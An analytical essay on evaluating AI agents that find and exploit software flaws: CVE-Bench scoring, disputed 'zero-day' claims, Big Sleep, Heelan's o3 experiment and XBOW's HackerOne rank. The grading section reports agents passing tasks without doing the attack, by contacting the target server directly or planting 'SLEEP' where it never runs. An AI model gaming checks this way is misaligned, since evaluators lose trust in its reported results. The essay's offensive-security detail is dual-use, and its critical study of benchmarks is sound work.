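The scores were far below 87 percent, though the paper is inconsistent about them. Zhu and colleagues wrote in the introduction that the best result at five attempts was 13 percent when the agent had the CVE description, but in the results and conclusion they gave 13 percent without the description and 25 percent with it. The second version is more likely to be right because it appears in more places and is consistent with a remark by Daniel Kang, the professor whose laboratory produced both papers, that agents scored about 10 percent without descriptions. Zhu and colleagues kept "up to 13%" as the headline figure in the abstract of the published conference version.

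Even the higher figure, ten flaws out of 40, has a confidence interval of about 13 to 41 percent, well below the range for the April 2024 result. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the tests differed in several ways. CVE-Bench included only critical flaws and tested a newer model, GPT-4o, with different agent programs. It also stopped each attempt after 30 steps, whereas the April agent had once needed 100.

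In *CVE-Bench*, a talk about the benchmark, Kang himself drew attention to the choice of flaws. He said he was "picking on my own lab" when he recalled that its system of cooperating agents had found and exploited up to 60 percent of 15 flaws without being given descriptions. He contrasted this with about 10 percent on CVE-Bench and concluded that unrepresentative flaws can change results greatly. He was discussing the lab's later paper on teams of agents, not replying to Rohlf or Taggart, but the same doubt applies to the April paper, which also used 15 flaws that the researchers had selected.

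In one CVE-Bench attack, a team of GPT-4o agents with access to sqlmap targeted a billing system with an SQL injection flaw. The agents used sqlmap to confirm the flaw, then tried 12 times to write the attack themselves and failed each time. They went back to sqlmap, which copied the whole database, including the secret table. The agents had found the flaw and stolen the data without being told where to look, but a conventional tool had supplied the exploit. This is only one case, but it supports Rohlf's view that agents of that period got much of their power from tools and code that people had already written.

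### Faults in the automatic grading

Some early CVE-Bench successes were not real. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang described two main faults and how they had fixed them.

The first flaw concerned the goal of making a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted that server, so agents passed by contacting it directly, without attacking the application. A GPT-4o agent consistently passed a fairly complex task this way, although the task was supposed to require building a malicious website. The fix affected three tasks and cut success rates by up to 10 percent.

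The second fault affected nine tasks that involved time-based blind SQL injection. The grader searched the database's records for the word SLEEP, the command for a pause. An agent could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that the database never ran. Kang pointed out in his talk that even an attempt to log in under the username "sleep" would leave the word in the records. The new version requires agents to extract data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 percent. That figure probably describes the affected tasks alone or a relative fall, because nine of the 40 tasks account for only 22.5 percentage points of the overall score.

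Zhu and colleagues also found that the grader had counted failed logins as successes in two tasks, and that one application let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. The original scores of 13 and 25 percent may therefore have been too high.

Some benchmark scores may also be too low. Bulanek (2026) reported in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* that the grader crashed on several targets and the benchmark recorded the crash as a failed attack. Bulanek runs a security company and noticed the problem while testing an agent, so he had some interest in finding the scores too low.

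### From 13 to 90 percent

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3-Codex model scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5.2-Codex 87 percent. The models had neither the CVE descriptions nor the applications' source code. OpenAI ran each task three times and reported the success rate of a single run, a stricter measure than the best of five attempts.

The result is not directly comparable with those of 2025. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems moving the benchmark to its own systems, and it used version 1.0, which, judging by its number, predates the grading fixes. Neither difference is large enough to explain the rise. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six missing tasks, its score would still have been about 77 percent. If every success on the 12 tasks with the two main grading faults had also been false, its score would have stayed above 45 percent.

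Tests on a corrected version also show progress, but much less. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models on all 40 tasks of version 2.1. The best, Kimi-K2.5, succeeded in 18.3 percent of single runs without the description and 26.1 percent with it. The researchers also tested Kimi-K2.5 in the team of agents that the Illinois laboratory had used in 2025, and in their own system, which rewrites its instructions and tools after each failure.

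| Test | Version and tasks | Model and agent | Attempts | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Original, 40 | GPT-4o, best agent | Best of 5 | 13% | 25% (13% in the introduction) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 1.0, 34 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Single run | 90% | Not tested |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | 2.1, 40 | Kimi-K2.5, simple agent | Single run | 18.3% | 26.1% |
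| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | 2.1, 40 | Kimi-K2.5, team of agents | Best of 4 | 35% | 37.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | 2.1, 40 | Kimi-K2.5, self-revising agent | Up to 16 runs | 37.5% | 45% |

The team of agents provides the closest like-for-like comparison with 2025. Without descriptions, the same design rose from at most 13 percent to 35 percent, with a newer model, stricter grading and one fewer attempt. The gap between that 35 percent and OpenAI's 90 percent could reflect a stronger model, a better agent, the older grading or the missing tasks, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

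OpenAI's own security experts considered the software flaws in the benchmark relatively straightforward. When OpenAI used the same 34 tasks for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it noted that flaws in web applications matter less to attackers than flaws in operating systems, so the score is a limited measure of overall risk. The security company Irregular separately tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage attacks, and the model failed every challenge.

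Rohlf's question about published exploits also applies, in a slightly different form, to the 90 percent figure. By February 2026 the 40 flaws had been public for more than a year and a half, and the benchmark's data and code for almost a year. The Illinois researchers stopped storing fixed secrets in version 2.0, in case new models had seen them in training. That change prevents a model from reciting a memorised secret, but a model could still recognise an old version of an application and recall how someone else broke into it.

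## What "zero-day" means

In April 2024, GPT-4 exploited only one of 15 flaws when Fang and colleagues withheld the CVE descriptions. Two months later, the group's *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a team of GPT-4 agents, also without the descriptions, exploited 53 percent of 15 flaws in real software. All 15 already had entries in the public CVE catalogue, although a practitioner would take the title to mean that the agents had attacked flaws the software's makers did not know about.

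### Four senses of the word

Practitioners usually call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't yet know about it and so cannot have started on a patch. A commenter on Schneier's June 2024 blog post about the paper quoted a definition from RAND, in which "zero-day" refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw.

Others define a zero-day by whether a patch exists. A second commenter under Schneier's post argued that a flaw remains a zero-day until a patch is available, even if the maker knows about it. Either way, the owner of a vulnerable server has no patch to install. Security Today's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) used the term in roughly this sense for the flaws in the group's April paper, which the researchers had called one-day vulnerabilities.

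People who test AI models use "zero-day" in two more senses. In the first, a flaw is a zero-day if it became public after the model's training data ended. Schneier explained the word this way, writing that the models "are not trained on them". In the second, a flaw is a zero-day if the prompt does not describe it, so the agent has to find it. Fang and colleagues' abstract describes flaws "unknown to the agent ahead of time", which covers both senses.

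To see how much these senses can differ, suppose a program for running online bookshops has an SQL injection flaw. A researcher reports it to the maker on 10 January, and the maker releases a patch and a CVE entry on 1 March. An agent then attacks a shop that still runs the old version. The agent's model has training data up to the previous December, except in the last row, where a newer model has data up to the end of March.

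| Date of attack and prompt | Maker unaware | No patch exists | Public only after training data ends | Not described in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January, no description | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 February, no description | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 April, no description | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 April, with the CVE description | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1 April, newer model, no description | No | No | No | Yes |

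The June 2024 tests resemble the attack on 1 April with the older model and no description. Schneier's wording is too broad because it would also cover the attack in which the agent has the CVE description. By that standard, the group had already demonstrated zero-day attacks in April, when it gave GPT-4 the descriptions.

In the body of the June paper, Fang and colleagues defined a zero-day differently, as a flaw unknown to the "deployer", meaning whoever runs the software. They added that the definition varies by source. By theirs, the bookshop flaw would still be a zero-day in April for any shop owner who had missed the announcement. Taken literally, their definition would exclude every flaw in the experiment, because the researchers had deployed the test sites themselves and knew their flaws.

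### A planner, a manager and six specialists

The single agent from April had tended to get stuck on one type of attack, so Fang and colleagues divided the work among several agents. They called this design HPTSA, for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents".

1. A planner explores the website, decides which pages and kinds of attack look promising, and writes instructions.
2. A manager chooses a specialist for the job. It also reads the results of earlier runs, so it can send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or try another one.
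3. The specialist attacks the site and reports back.

Of the six specialist agents, four each handled one type of attack (cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery, or planting code in page templates). Another used the ZAP scanner, and the last was a general web hacker. All six had a browser, a terminal and a way to manage files, and the researchers gave each one five or six documents.

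The researchers described one run against flusity-CMS, a program for managing website content, in which they gave the agents a login. The cross-site scripting specialist used the login but produced only a list of ideas on its first try. On its second, it successfully placed a script in a post, but this was not the flaw in the CVE entry. On its third, it found the recorded flaw, in the image gallery. The SQL injection specialist then failed three times. Finally, the cross-site request forgery specialist received the narrower task of examining the menus and actions on the administrator's page. It exploited another recorded flaw by writing an attack that would make a logged-in administrator unknowingly create a new menu.

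The team did badly when nothing on the site pointed to the vulnerable page. In alf.io, a ticket reservation system, the vulnerable address appeared neither on the site nor in the public documentation, and the agents never found it. They also missed an SQL injection on a page with no visible input fields.

### What the agents knew about their targets

The June experiment addresses Rohlf's suspicion that GPT-4 had simply found published exploits on the web much better. Fang and colleagues wrote that they "manually ensured" that the agents did not search for the flaws, but did not explain how. GPT-4's training data ended in December 2023, and the earliest CVE entry in the list is from 1 February 2024.

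That date is when the CVE entry became public, which may be well after someone found the flaw. IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) confused publication with discovery by reporting that all the flaws had been discovered after GPT-4's training data ended. A bug report or a code change can be public before the CVE entry, so the training data could have included some trace of a flaw. The risk is probably small for flaws in little-known programs.

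The prompts are a bigger concern. The researchers used one template but modified it for each vulnerability. In the peer-reviewed version of the same title, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) explained that this gave agents "the necessary information, such as a user account". An account is a real advantage, because an intruder attacking the flusity gallery on a live site would first need access to the administrator's pages. The forged menu request is more realistic, since an attacker could install a copy of the program, practise on it, and then trick a real administrator into opening the result.

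Zhu and colleagues listed the general contents of the prompts: a claim that the site's owner had given permission, the goal of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and each agent's role. Nothing in the list would tell an agent where to look. But they kept the full prompts private at OpenAI's request, so readers cannot check what they added for each flaw.

### From 53 percent to 42

The results changed considerably between the preprint and the version of March 2026.

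| | Preprint, June 2024 | Peer-reviewed version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 15 in the text, 14 in the table | 14 |
| Solved at least once in five attempts | 53% | 42% |
| Successful single runs | 33.3% (18% in the cost section) | 18% |
| Single-run success compared with one GPT-4 agent, no description | 4.5 times as high | 4.3 times as high |
| Average cost of a run | $4.39 | $4.39 |

The 53 percent figure must be based on 15 flaws, because eight out of 15 is 53 percent and no whole number out of 14 gives that result. The preprint's table lists only 14, so it seems to omit one. The later version also replaced two of the listed flaws, in WPZest and Reportico, with flaws in Dolibarr and Zabbix. Zhu and colleagues had added a rule that they must be able to exploit every flaw by hand, which may be why those two were removed.

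These changes could explain the fall from eight solved flaws to six. If the eight included the two dropped flaws and the unlisted one, and the six included one of the two replacements, the team would have solved five of the 12 flaws common to both lists each time.

The single-run figure is harder to explain this way, because the preprint is inconsistent. Its cost section gives $24.39 per successful exploit, which is $4.39 divided by 18 percent. At 33.3 percent, the cost would have been about $13. The cost section therefore already used the lower rate in June 2024, and the 33.3 percent was probably a mistake. Zhu and colleagues did not explain the change. Their cost per run is identical to the preprint's even though two of the targets were new, so they may have carried over the old cost figures.

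The group made at least some of the corrections in March 2025, a year before the peer-reviewed version came out. It changed the figures in the abstract of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) to 14 flaws and a 4.3-fold improvement. Press reports from June 2024 still carry the old numbers.

Neither headline percentage is precise, because each is based on so few flaws. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 71 percent for six out of 14, and from about 27 to 79 percent for eight out of 15. The evidence that a team outperforms a single agent is stronger. The percentages and ratios in the later version are consistent with 13 successes in 70 runs for the team and three in 70 for one GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws. When the researchers removed the planner and manager and chose specialists at random, the success rate fell to a thirteenth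 of the full team's, or about one run in 70.

A stronger model did not improve the score. Zhu and colleagues also ran the team with o3, a later OpenAI model designed for reasoning, and it solved 36 percent of the flaws in five attempts. In 30 percent of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the site. Two openly available models solved none of the flaws.

### The case for the researchers' usage

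A repeatable test has to use known flaws, because researchers need to know where a flaw is to score an agent. The most they can do is keep that knowledge from the agent. Like an attacker looking for an unreported flaw, the agent then has only the software and a general knowledge of web attacks. Zhu and colleagues made this reasoning more explicit by adding that a one-day vulnerability is "known to the attacker". On this view, the same flaw can be a zero-day for one attacker and a one-day for another.

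Other benchmarks use the term in the same way. CVE-Bench, from the same laboratory, has a "zero-day setting" that omits descriptions of the vulnerabilities. Papernotes' *ZeroDayBench* summarizes a 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents can repair flaws. The benchmark has five levels of information, and "zero-day" is the level with no hints. It includes 22 new vulnerabilities, created by copying the patterns of eight known ones into other programs, so no model could have seen them in training.

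Even with the description withheld, the test differed from a real search in an important way, because the agents attacked only programs with a flaw that a person had already found. Undiscovered flaws in heavily tested software are probably harder to find, while neglected software may be full of easy ones. The 42 percent therefore does not estimate how often the team would succeed against flaws nobody knows about. Kang told IT Brew that nothing prevented attackers from using the method on zero-days at the time. He was right that the method does not depend on a CVE entry, but the experiment did not measure how well it would work on undiscovered flaws.

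### What readers took the word to mean

The argument under Schneier's post began when a commenter, SHL, insisted that security professionals recognise only one meaning of "zero-day" and that Schneier should use it. Another, Winter, replied that the researchers had defined their term, so people discussing the paper should accept that definition. SHL's claim was too strong, since the same thread included the RAND definition, the view that only a patch ends zero-day status, and a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş that defined zero-day attacks by the lack of public disclosure. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter who quoted that study, concluded that the industry had no consensus. Most of the commenters used pseudonyms, so it is unclear how many worked in security.

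Even so, the practitioners' objection does not need a single correct definition. It is enough that readers would take "zero-day" to mean new flaws in live software, and many did:

- New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* described the targets as vulnerabilities "that aren't yet known". Slashdot's *Teams of Coordinated GPT-4 Bots Can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities, Researchers Warn* passed the story on to a technical readership, where one reader headed a comment "Not a zero day".
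- On an electronics forum, madires (2024), in *using GPT-4 to find 0-days*, called $24.39 per zero-day a bargain. That price applies to sites that the researchers knew were vulnerable, and it bought an attack on a flaw that was already public.
- The security company ThreatDown, in *Teams of AI agents can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities*, introduced zero-days as a valuable commodity among cybercriminals. They are valuable because no one can patch against them, which is not true of a flaw once its maker has released a fix.
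- Almost two years later, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) stated that the teams had exploited "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". This is wrong for every flaw in the paper's table.

Schneier avoided the mistake by saying that the models were not finding new vulnerabilities. Winter was right that the researchers had defined their term, but most people who repeated the claim left out the definition. A title that referred to vulnerabilities "without a description" would have been accurate and hard to misread. The objection applies to the title, but the experiment is still a reasonable test of whether agents can find and exploit a flaw without being told about it.

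Only one attack the researchers described, in which the specialist placed a script in a flusity post, might have involved a zero-day in the practitioners' sense. Fang and colleagues noted that this was not the flaw in the CVE entry but did not say whether anyone had reported it before. It may not have been a flaw at all, since some programs of this kind deliberately let administrators publish scripts.

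## What "novel" means

In his post about the June 2024 paper, Schneier wrote that the models were exploiting zero-days "in new ways". An old flaw can have a new exploit, and a new flaw can have no exploit at all, so "novel" can mean at least four things:

- A new instance of a known kind of flaw. Someone finds an SQL injection in a program where nobody had reported one. The type of mistake is decades old, but the maker did not know about this occurrence.
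- A variant of a flaw that the maker has already fixed. The same mistake survives elsewhere in the code, or the fix closed only one of several routes to it.
- A new exploit for a known flaw. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight flaws that already had patches.
- A new kind of flaw or technique, with no close precedent in published work.

### How often people find something new

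Human attackers rarely need a new kind of flaw or technique. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) covers the 58 publicly disclosed zero-days that defenders caught attackers using that year, and only two stood out as novel. Thirty-nine were memory corruption flaws, which let an attacker make a program misuse its own memory and have been standard for decades.

Both exceptions came from FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones. One, the exploit that impressed Stone's colleagues, relied on a classic arithmetic error. The other escaped the sandbox, the barrier that confines an app, using only logic errors instead of the usual memory corruption. So even these two were new more for their technique than for the kind of flaw they exploited.

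Variants are much more common. According to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), 17 of the 41 zero-days that defenders caught in 2022 were variants of publicly known flaws, up from a quarter in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had used in the previous two years. Google says this is partly because software makers often block only the route shown in a proof of concept and leave others open.

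These reviews cover only attacks that someone detected, and a truly new technique may be harder to detect. Attackers have little reason to invent one while the old methods work, so the figures do not show what the best researchers could do if they had to. But anyone who dismisses an AI-found flaw because its type is already known would also have to dismiss nearly all the zero-days of 2021.

### Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite

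On 1 November 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent it had built with Google DeepMind, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Big Sleep could read the source code and run the program in a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting software as it runs.

The team had the agent look for variants of past mistakes, reasoning that a mistake made once has probably been made elsewhere. They thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search because it gave the model a definite place to start. The programmer Willison (2024), in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, identified this as a key insight. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a change and its description, and asked it to check the current code for any remaining related problems.

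The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and began with a change to how SQLite handles the conditions in certain queries. The agent flagged a possible error in the altered code and tried to trigger it with a test that came with the change. The test needed an extension that was missing from the agent's copy of SQLite, so the agent substituted generate_series, a feature that produces a list of numbers. The agent eventually crashed the program, though through a slightly different error from the one it had flagged.

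SQLite numbers a table's columns and uses −1 for a row's internal ID. The function behind generate_series did not allow for this, so when a query filtered by row ID, the function tried to write to position −2 of a list, which is before the list's start. In the agent's copy, a debugging check caught this and stopped the program. Finished versions leave out that check, so the function would overwrite neighbouring memory, and the researchers judged that an attacker could probably exploit this. The agent stopped at the crash and did not write an exploit.

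The agent was looking for a variant, but the researchers described the flaw it found as only loosely related to the change it started from, and they did not say that this change had fixed a vulnerability. The result is better described as a new instance of a known kind of flaw. The agent found it while looking for something else, as the researchers noted human variant hunters often do.

Google reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code had reached an official release. It was a zero-day in the sense that the developers did not know about it, but ordinary users were never exposed. Google presented this as an advantage for defenders, who can fix such flaws before attackers can exploit them. Finding the flaw this early also meant that other researchers had little time to find it first.

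### What the fuzzers had missed

Developers had long tested SQLite by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. They had missed this flaw, even though a one-line query could trigger it, because the main fuzzing set-ups never ran the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, used a version of SQLite without the generate_series function. Another set-up contained a copy of the function from before the flaw existed. A third could have reached the flaw, but few people seemed to use it.

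The Big Sleep team then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a standard fuzzer. They made sure its sample inputs contained the relevant keywords, but it found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. After giving AFL further help, such as adding the keywords to its dictionary, they concluded that it would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash.

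Rohlf had wanted this sort of comparison with existing tools from the website paper in February. The comparison does not show that the agent was better than fuzzing in general. The researchers acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to database queries, because the program rejects most random text as invalid. They thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They also did not report how many runs had failed or what the search had cost, so readers cannot compare the effort involved.

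### Claims to be first

Google's claim to be first came with several conditions. It believed its AI agent was the first publicly shown to find a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

Alfredo Ortega, a security researcher, disputed even this narrow version. In an August 2024 post to a security mailing list, *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* (Ortega, 2024), he had reported a memory error in the kernel, or core, of the OpenBSD operating system. He had found it almost six months earlier with the language model Mistral-Medium, and he linked to a description of the flaw and to his tool. Kowatek's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, a repost of a news story, quotes him as calling Google's claim "an honest mistake" and saying that the team "just needed to Google it".

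Google's wording is accurate only if Ortega's "simple tool" was not an agent, the flaw he reported was not exploitable, or OpenBSD is not widely used. These distinctions matter little to someone who wants to know whether language models can find flaws in real software. If Ortega's account is right, they could do so months earlier than Google's announcement suggested.

Several other claims were close in time:

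- Another Google team had reported a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on 16 September. According to Google's *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024), the flaw had probably been there for two decades. In that project, AI wrote the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test, and conventional fuzzing did the rest.
- Three days before Google's announcement, Karger (2024), in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days*, wrote that the start-up ZeroPath's tool had been finding critical zero-days since July, including some in projects owned by Netflix and Salesforce.
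- The security company Protect AI's description of its tool Vulnhuntr, which appears on Ecosyste.ms, claims the "world's first autonomous AI-discovered" zero-days.
- Google itself credited Team Atlanta, a group in the DARPA contest, with an earlier and less serious SQLite flaw that had inspired the choice of target.

The headline of the story about Ortega left out all of Google's conditions and announced the "first vulnerability found using AI". Ortega's account is enough to show that this was false.

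Later "firsts" had different conditions. In 2025, Google Cloud presented Big Sleep as the first AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. The vulnerability was another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about, according to Google's *A summer of security* (2025). The agent had found it with the help of Google's intelligence about those attackers, so the flaw was new to SQLite's developers but not to the attackers. In May 2026, Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported what Google thought might be the first known case of criminals using AI to discover and weaponize a zero-day. These claims could all be true, because each describes a different event.

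### Two hundred runs on the Linux kernel

In May 2025, Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* described a new flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan sent source code to OpenAI's o3 and read its replies, without building an agent.

Heelan had already found a "use-after-free" flaw while examining ksmbd by hand. In such a flaw, a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using it, and an attacker may have filled it with other data in the meantime. This one occurred during login with Kerberos, an authentication system. When o3 came out, Heelan tested whether the model could find the flaw too.

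He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, or 27,000 tokens. In the prompt, he explained what ksmbd does and how someone might attack it, told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, and urged it to report no flaws rather than false ones. He had not tested whether these instructions helped, and compared writing them to "saying a prayer". Later he gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens.

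| Model | Lines of code | Runs | Runs that found the Kerberos flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 100 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 12,000 | 100 | 1 |

With the smaller amount of code, o3 reported no flaw in 66 runs and produced 28 false positives. These and the eight correct reports add up to 102, so at least one of Heelan's figures is slightly wrong. He concluded that o3 was two to three times as good as Claude Sonnet 3.7 on this test. The evidence for that is thin, because two equally good models would differ by at least as much as eight to three about one time in five.

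The reports on the larger amount of code included the new flaw, which was in the part of ksmbd that logs a user off. Two connections can share one session, and if one logs off while the other is still handling a request, the kernel deletes a user record that the other is still using. Heelan believed this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a flaw that depends on simultaneous connections in this way.

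He estimated the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. With a success rate this low, the number of runs matters a lot. If o3 has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw in each run, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will all miss it.

### What Heelan knew and what o3 added

Heelan used his expertise at every stage. He chose the target and the kind of flaw to look for, and he explained the software to the model. For the smaller test, he included functions up to three calls deep because understanding the flaw he already knew about required reading that far. The larger test depended less on such knowledge, since he included the handlers for every command, but he still had to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones. He had used shared sessions to reach an earlier flaw in ksmbd, which put him in a good position to do so.

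Heelan did not realise that his proposed fix for the Kerberos flaw was inadequate until he read o3's report on the logoff code. He had proposed clearing the program's reference to the user record immediately after deleting the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. He then reread the reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that some contained the same mistake, but others described the problem. OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) lists the same gap in the Kerberos fix as a separate vulnerability.

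Heelan said that "in theory" he would have done a better job with o3, but that with so many false positives he might not have read each report closely enough to notice the better fix.

### Whether a known pattern in a new place counts

A reader named Ryan argued in the comments that the discovery was unsurprising because the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan had used as a test. He said that language models only predict which characters come next, and that Heelan had discovered the flaw himself when he reviewed the output.

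The two flaws are close relatives, since in both the kernel deletes the same user record too early. But in describing his prompts, Heelan mentions only a general instruction to look for use-after-free flaws, and no description of the Kerberos flaw that o3 could have imitated. The resemblance probably comes more from his choice of code than from his prompts.

Heelan replied that he was not claiming the model thinks as people do, and that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve". He found it more useful to treat a language model like a fuzzer, which can produce 99 percent nonsense and still be worth running if there is a way to check the results. Ryan accepted this but still worried that security teams would hand all their analysis to such models. In this experiment, Heelan checked the results himself, so the comparison with a fuzzer leaves out the time an expert spends checking.

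A stronger reply to Ryan is that professionals also find flaws by looking for known patterns in new places, so a definition of "novel" that excludes this work would also exclude much of what vulnerability researchers do. Stone described how the researchers Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi studied a flaw that attackers had used against Apple devices in 2020, found a close variant, and presented it at a security conference. Attackers exploited the same variant on Macs. Google advised defenders to respond to every zero-day by looking for other places where the bug might exist.

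This reply does not show that AI can find new kinds of flaw, and neither Big Sleep nor Heelan's experiment provided evidence that it can. The question was still open when Davis (2026) wrote, in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, that new bugs were indisputably being found but that it was unclear whether the classes of vulnerability were changing. The difference matters in practice because a defence against a whole class of flaws can stop one that no one has seen before, provided it belongs to that class. CHERI, the processor design Davis was writing about, protects against memory errors in this way.

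### Why these results met less resistance

The objections to these two results were narrower than those to the academic papers. Ortega questioned who had been first, and Ryan questioned what the model understood, but neither denied that the flaws were real. On the forum Lobsters, a commenter replying to ohrv in the thread *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* praised Heelan for setting up a controlled test and checking the output by hand.

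One reason is that the software's maintainers confirmed the flaws. SQLite's developers fixed theirs the day they heard about it, and the kernel's CVE entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899*, lists the logoff flaw as resolved. Fang and colleagues could not have offered this kind of proof, because they tested their agents on flaws that others had already reported.

Practitioners could also examine the evidence themselves. Google published the query that crashed SQLite and excerpts from the agent's work. Heelan published his prompts, the code and sample reports, and admitted that he had lost the original code file and recreated it. Fang and colleagues had kept their prompts private and released no logs.

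Heelan's claim was easier to believe because he published how often o3 had been wrong. Google gave no failure rates for Big Sleep, although it called the results "highly experimental" and conceded that a specialised fuzzer might do as well. Heelan's tone may also have helped, because he reassured expert readers, the people best able to criticise him, that the machines "aren't about to replace you".

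## What a place at the top of a leaderboard measures

SQLite's developers confirmed Big Sleep's finding by fixing the flaw. The start-up XBOW sought the same kind of confirmation on a much larger scale by sending the findings of its AI penetration tester, also called XBOW, to companies that take reports through HackerOne. Each company decides whether a report describes a real problem. In June 2025, the start-up announced in *The Road to Top 1* that its tool had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Practitioners argued about how serious the flaws were, how much people had helped the tool, and what the rank meant, though few denied that it had found real flaws.

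### How reports become a rank

Besides bug bounties, HackerOne hosts vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports without paying for them. Its main ranking is based on points called reputation. Under the current rules, set out in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new member starts with 100 points and gains seven when a company accepts a report as valid ("triaged"). The member keeps those points if the company then fixes the flaw and loses them if it closes the report in any other way. A member gains nothing for a report closed as "informative", loses five points for one closed as "not applicable", and loses ten for spam.

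An accepted report earns seven points, and a bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment. Someone who reports eight minor flaws to unpaid programmes therefore gets 56 points, almost as many as the 57 for one exceptional flaw that earns an unusually large bounty.

HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes several rankings. Some cover only paid or only unpaid programmes, some cover one type of flaw, and one counts only reports of high or critical severity. The country rankings include only members who chose to appear under a country. The contest also restarts every three months, as Juang, Bekkema and Wong explained in *"I am the greatest!" New HackerOne Quarterly Leaderboards*. First place in the US therefore means the most points in a limited period among the participants listed under the US.

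Total points reward volume, so HackerOne also publishes two averages, which it defines in *Signal & Impact*. Signal is the average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and is meant to show how often someone's reports are valid. Impact, from 0 to 50, reflects the size of the bounties and covers only paid programmes.

A different formula can reverse the order. The separate ranking in HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies a member's reputation by their Signal and Impact percentiles. A member with 3,000 reputation points who is at the 50th percentile on both would score 750. A member with 1,000 points who is at the 95th percentile on both would score about 900 and rank higher. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, says in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW's first place was "measured by reputation".

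### What happened to 1,060 reports

XBOW wrote that it had submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities. The outcomes it listed add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Points per report under HackerOne's current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved (the company fixed the flaw) | 130 | 7, plus any bounty points |
| Triaged (accepted but not fixed) | 303 | 7, plus any bounty points |
| New | 33 | None yet |
| Pending review | 125 | None yet |
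| Duplicate of another report | 208 | Between −5 and 2 |
| Informative | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if the reporter withdrew it |

By the strictest count, companies had confirmed 12 percent of the reports, those whose flaws they had fixed. Adding the triaged reports gives 433, or 41 percent. The most generous count, 61 percent, also includes the duplicates, because many of them probably described real flaws that someone else had reported first. Leaving out the 158 undecided reports raises the last two figures to 49 and 72 percent.

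The strict count understates XBOW's accuracy, because a flaw is real whether or not anyone fixes it. But even the most generous count contradicts XBOW's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". By XBOW's own figures, 209 reports had been closed as informative, which means the companies had not accepted them as valid.

XBOW said that many of the informative reports described flaws that a programme's rules excluded. Some companies exclude flaws in third-party software, for instance, or whole classes of vulnerability. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, gave the same explanation under the user name moyix in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. Another user had pointed out that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of the 24 reports it had closed, while the telecoms company AT&T had accepted three of 43. A gap that wide is hard to explain by the tool's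 accuracy alone. Others in the thread noted that AT&T's programme excluded far more than Disney's, and that Disney paid no bounties.

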